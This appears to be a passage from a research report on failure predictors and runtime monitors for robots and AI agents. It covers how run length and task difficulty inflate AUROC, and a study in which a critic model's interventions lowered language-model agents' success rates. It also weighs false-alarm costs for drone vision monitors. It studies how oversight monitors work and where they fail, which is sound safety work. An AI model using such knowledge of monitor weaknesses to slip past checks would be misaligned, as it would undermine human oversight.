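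All 262 failed runs in *RESCUE* ended at the 220-step time limit, while successful runs stopped as soon as the arm finished the task. A score that counted a run's checkpoints therefore had an AUROC of 1.000 on all 18 validation sets and all three held-out sets. That score is useless as an alarm because nobody knows a run's length until it ends.

Run length can also inflate the AUROC of other scores that don't measure it directly. For example, the number of steps since the arm last made progress tends to rise with time, so comparing runs by their highest score makes longer runs look more likely to fail. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used only an early part of each run, this progress monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637, so most of its apparent ability to predict failure had come from the extra time.

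Task difficulty can mislead in a similar way. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), which studies AI agents that write software, warns that a predictor can get a high AUROC because some problems are harder or some agents weaker, even if it learns nothing from the run itself. It recommends comparing runs on the same problem, and comparing the predictor with reference predictors that don't use data from the run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) similarly compares successes and failures by the same model on the same task.

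If a drone's test set mixed flights at midday and at dusk, a failure predictor that only detected dusk would score well, because more failures happen then. But it could not separate failures from correct outputs among the dusk images. Comparing failures with correct outputs from the same flight would reveal this.

### Accurate prediction without prevention

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found that acting on accurate failure predictions can make an agent perform worse. They studied language-model agents that answer questions or carry out simulated household tasks in several steps. A separate model, the critic, predicted whether the agent would fail, with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

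They ran the same tasks with and without the critic. The recovery rate is the share of originally failed tasks that succeed with the critic, and the disruption rate is the share of originally successful tasks that fail with it. Then:

change in success rate = failure rate × recovery rate − success rate × disruption rate

The critic therefore helps only if

failure rate > disruption rate / (recovery rate + disruption rate)

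On a set of questions that agents usually answered correctly, one agent's success rate fell from 64.0% to 38.5% even with the best variant of the intervention, while another's stayed at 70.3%. The critic helped a little on household tasks, which agents usually failed. In a 50-task pilot, one agent failed 89% of the time, with a recovery rate of 12% and a disruption rate of 56%. Those two rates give a break-even failure rate of 82%, which is below 89%, so the formula correctly predicted a gain. In the full test, the largest statistically significant gain was 2.8 percentage points.

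Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even a perfect critic, which intervened only in tasks that were going to fail, would have raised success on the questions by only 4 to 8 points. One agent succeeded 57% of the time without interventions, 51% with the critic's interventions, and 49% with equally frequent interventions at random moments. Most of the damage came from interrupting the agent in its first steps, when it was already on the way to a correct answer.

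If a robot fails on 1% of its runs, and a predictor and fallback together rescue 90% of those, the overall success rate still falls if they disrupt more than 0.9% of the other runs. But a drone that lands because of a false alarm has failed its mission without hurting anyone, so its designers may accept many such landings to prevent one crash. Safety gain and availability cost measure these outcomes separately, whereas a success rate combines them.

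A robot can also fail when its predictor works but its fallback is too weak. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined 30 simulated driving runs that failed despite its monitor, and the fallback had started in all of them. The paper attributes the failures more to the fallback's limited ability to recover in dense traffic than to detection, although in some runs the fallback took over too late to recover.

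### From robot arms to vision monitors

*RESCUE*'s results need several adjustments before they can be applied to a camera-steered drone, most importantly to the costs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assumed these costs and counted only time and resets. They tried valuing a typical successful run at between 0.05 and 0.5 resets, and the progress monitor still cost more than it saved. But none of these values includes damage or injury, and every failure in the simulation was a timeout that caused no damage.

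Adding even modest damage to their formula reverses the result. If each failed run also caused damage worth 0.6 of a reset, and the alarm always came early enough to prevent it, the progress monitor would break even at its actual false-alarm rate of 7.25%. A collision with a person is far worse than 0.6 of a reset, but the alarm would still have to come before the collision, and this monitor's average alarm came more than halfway through the run.

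Whether a monitor lowers cost also depends on how often the robot fails. In the tests with noise added to the arm's movements, the monitor modelled on *SAFE* had a lower cost than never intervening in three of six held-out evaluations. The largest saving, 0.043 resets per completed task, came where 34% of runs failed. A robot fit for deployment would fail far less often, which makes each false alarm harder to justify on cost alone. If only 1% of runs failed and the other costs stayed about the same, even a detector that caught every failure would have a higher cost than never intervening once it raised false alarms on more than about 0.2% of successful runs.

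On the other hand, a vision monitor's false alarm may be much less disruptive than a reset. False alarms trigger the example robot's fallback about 990 times per run. If the robot is a drone that hovers for three seconds each time, it loses about 50 minutes of a run that lasts nearly three hours. Its battery may not allow that much hovering, but the drone can carry on from where it stopped. Preventing one crash could well be worth 50 minutes, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' formula for resets would not show this.

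The monitors also predict different things. A robot arm can fail even when its vision is accurate, for example because its grip is loose, and a large vision error may have no effect on a run. *RESCUE* therefore does not show how often an error above a perception bound leads to an accident. Measuring this would require branching from vision failures instead of failed tasks, with the fallback in one branch and the normal controller in the other. Sinha and colleagues came close to this in their taxiing experiment when they checked whether the aircraft would have left the runway without the fallback.

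Applying the method to vision requires the simulator to reproduce the camera images as well as the robot's motion. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues replayed 3,000 checkpoints and got exactly the same joint movements each time. But a stricter test showed that the policy's observations did not match on tasks with sensor noise, so they corrected the software and reran those branches. With glare or fog, a similar mistake could turn a failure into a correct output without anyone noticing.

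Many branches don't make up for a small number of original failures either. *RESCUE* has 128,340 branches but only 262 failed runs, and the altered tasks were all variants of ten basic ones. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues treated the basic tasks, rather than the runs, as the independent units, the upper end of the confidence interval for the progress monitor's extra cost rose from 0.139 to 0.279. Similarly, a drone team that replayed one dusk flight a thousand times would learn very little about flying in fog.
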